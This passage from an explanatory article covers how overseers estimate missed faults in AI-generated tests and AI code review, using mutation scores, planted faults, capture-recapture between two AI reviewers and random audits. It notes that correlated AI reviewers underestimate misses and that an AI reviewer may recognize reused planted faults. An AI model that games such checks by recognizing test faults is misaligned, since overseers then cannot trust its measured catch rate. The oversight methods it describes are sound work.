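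*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) compared mutation scores with real bug detection for AI-written tests, using 11 models and 318 Java methods with known bugs. Models whose tests killed more mutants (deliberately introduced faults) also caught more real bugs, with a correlation as high as 0.86, though that figure comes from only 13 model settings. Among test suites written by the same model, the correlation was weak. A mutation score may therefore help a team choose a model, but it is a poor guide to which of that model's test suites will catch a bug.

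Those results apply to tests written from correct code. Zhao and colleagues point out that mutation analysis doesn't work if the code is already faulty, because it rules out the tests that expose the fault, as do test generators that keep only passing tests. A test that expects the faulty function's $116 could kill many mutants and raise the score. Mutation also changes only existing code, so it can't easily imitate a rule that the programmer forgot to write.

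Meta uses mutants to look for faults in code changes before they reach the main codebase. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen et al., 2026) describes how a language model reads a proposed change and lists ways it could go wrong. The system then builds a mutant of the old code for each risk and writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the mutant. If one of these tests also fails on the proposed change, the change may contain a fault. The system produced at least one warning for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% for an older mutation-based tool that didn't take the change into account.

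Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 warnings. The engineers confirmed eight faults, four of which would have caused serious failures, and said that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. These tests check for unintended behavior of any kind, not just crashes, so they could reduce the skew. But we can't tell from the confirmed faults how many others the system missed.

### Comparing two reviewers' findings

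An overseer can also estimate misses without planting anything, by having two reviewers check the same work separately. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists, who mark the animals they catch and see how many turn up in a second catch. If the reviewers find *a* and *b* faults, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *ab* / *c*.

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) gives the mathematician George Pólya's reasoning. If two reviewers catch shares *p* and *q* of all *N* faults, they find *a* ≈ *pN* and *b* ≈ *qN* faults. If they work independently, they have *c* ≈ *pqN* faults in common, so *ab*/*c* ≈ *N*. For example, if they find 40 and 30 logic faults with 12 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 58, so about 42 remain.

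When reviewers tend to find the same faults, *c* is too large and the estimate is too low. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reviewed 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. One found 56 and the other 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates 102 errors in total, 17 of them missed, but the two reviewers had missed 65. The counts are approximate because a program matched findings to errors, but the difference is large.

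The estimate is also far too low in the earlier example, where two reviewers each miss 5% of easy faults and 80% of hard ones.

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Found by each reviewer | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Found by both | 722 | 8 | 730 |
| Found by at least one | 798 | 72 | 870 |
| Estimated total | 800 | 200 | 877 |
| Estimated misses | 2 | 128 | 7 |
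| Actual misses | 2 | 128 | 130 |

The formula is right for each group but misses almost the whole problem when the groups are combined. Overseers should therefore apply it to each class of fault separately, though this helps only partly because a class such as logic faults still contains both easy and hard ones.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on NASA inspections of documents with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The inspectors were human, and adding more AI reviewers might help less if they make similar mistakes. It's safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

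### Random audits

In a random audit, the overseer picks outputs at random, however hard they are to check, and checks each one thoroughly. This method doesn't depend on planted faults being realistic or on reviewers being independent.

Suppose an auditor uses the shop's discount policy to recalculate 300 random orders and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 4.9% at an error rate of 1% and lower at higher rates, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons the general rule that after *n* cases without a complication, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

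A limit of 1% still allows 10,000 wrong prices in a million orders, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean checks. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor notices only half of them, the upper limit rises to 2%. If the auditor skips orders that take too long to check, the limit doesn't apply to them. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) found in simulations that estimates are biased when the chance of an audit is related to what the auditor is measuring.

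Random audits are an inefficient way to catch errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a team can check 200. A random sample catches about 20 errors and leaves an error rate of 10% in the other 800. If targeted checks catch 60, a formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a remaining error rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.2) = 5%. But the team can't work out the overall error rate from targeted checks alone.

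*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and targeted audits to collect that tax. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and do not target areas where the IRS already knows there are problems.

Targeted IRS audits also vary in cost, since the agency can do some by mail while others require interviews or visits. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), budget cuts reduced the overall audit rate from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016. For people earning $1 million to $5 million, the rate fell more steeply, from about 8% to 2.2%. We would expect this pattern if the IRS had cut its most expensive audits first, but the figures alone don't show why the rates fell.

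### Setting budgets by estimated misses

An overseer can use these estimates to budget for the faults it has missed, rather than in proportion to those it has found. In the seeding example, about 10 crash faults and 80 logic faults remain. Suppose a manager has $10,000 and, as in the earlier budget example, finding a crash fault costs $50 and finding a logic fault costs $500. Dividing the money in proportion to past findings would put $1,818 into logic faults, enough to find three. Using the estimates, the manager would spend $500 on the remaining crash faults and $9,500 on logic faults, enough to find 19. The real numbers would probably be lower, because the remaining faults tend to be harder to find.

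The estimate also costs money. Someone who knows the discount policy has to invent each logic fault, confirm that it breaks the policy and remove it before release. If that costs $100 per fault, planting 20 costs $2,000, which leaves the manager enough money to find 15 logic faults instead of 19. That is still five times as many as under the split by findings.

Twenty planted faults give an imprecise estimate, but it may be good enough. If the overseer catches four of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate is 6% to 44%, so it has missed between about 26 and 330 real logic faults. Even 26 is more than the manager has the budget to find, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change the budget.

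Litvak's experiment suggests that making good planted faults takes much more effort than running the reviewers. GPT-5.5 reviewed each paper for about $0.30, but the first set of errors was too easy, and Litvak needed several more attempts to make a useful one. Crash faults are easier to plant because tools can insert them automatically and confirm that they cause a crash. An overseer that measured its catch rate only on faults that are easy to plant would learn the least about logic faults, where it probably misses the most.

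Random audits can cost even more. At $100 per check, 300 checks would cost $30,000, three times the manager's budget. Thirty checks would cost $3,000, but a clean result would only lower the upper limit to about 10%. The manager also shouldn't compare the upper limits of classes with different sample sizes. A class with 30 clean checks would look ten times as bad as one with 300, even though neither had produced an error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing risks this way can lead to incoherent decisions.

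It takes less work to plant faults only in the classes where the result could change the budget, and to keep a small random audit for failures that nobody thought to plant. If two reviewers already check the same work, comparing their findings adds a minimum estimate of what they missed, with little extra effort.

The overseer would have to repeat the measurement to detect drift. If its catch rate for planted logic faults fell from 20% to 10% over a year while the rate for crashes stayed at 90%, the skew toward crashes would be growing, even if the list of findings looked the same. Each round needs new faults of similar difficulty, because an AI reviewer trained on the old ones may recognize them. At $100 each, 20 new logic faults every quarter would cost $8,000 a year.
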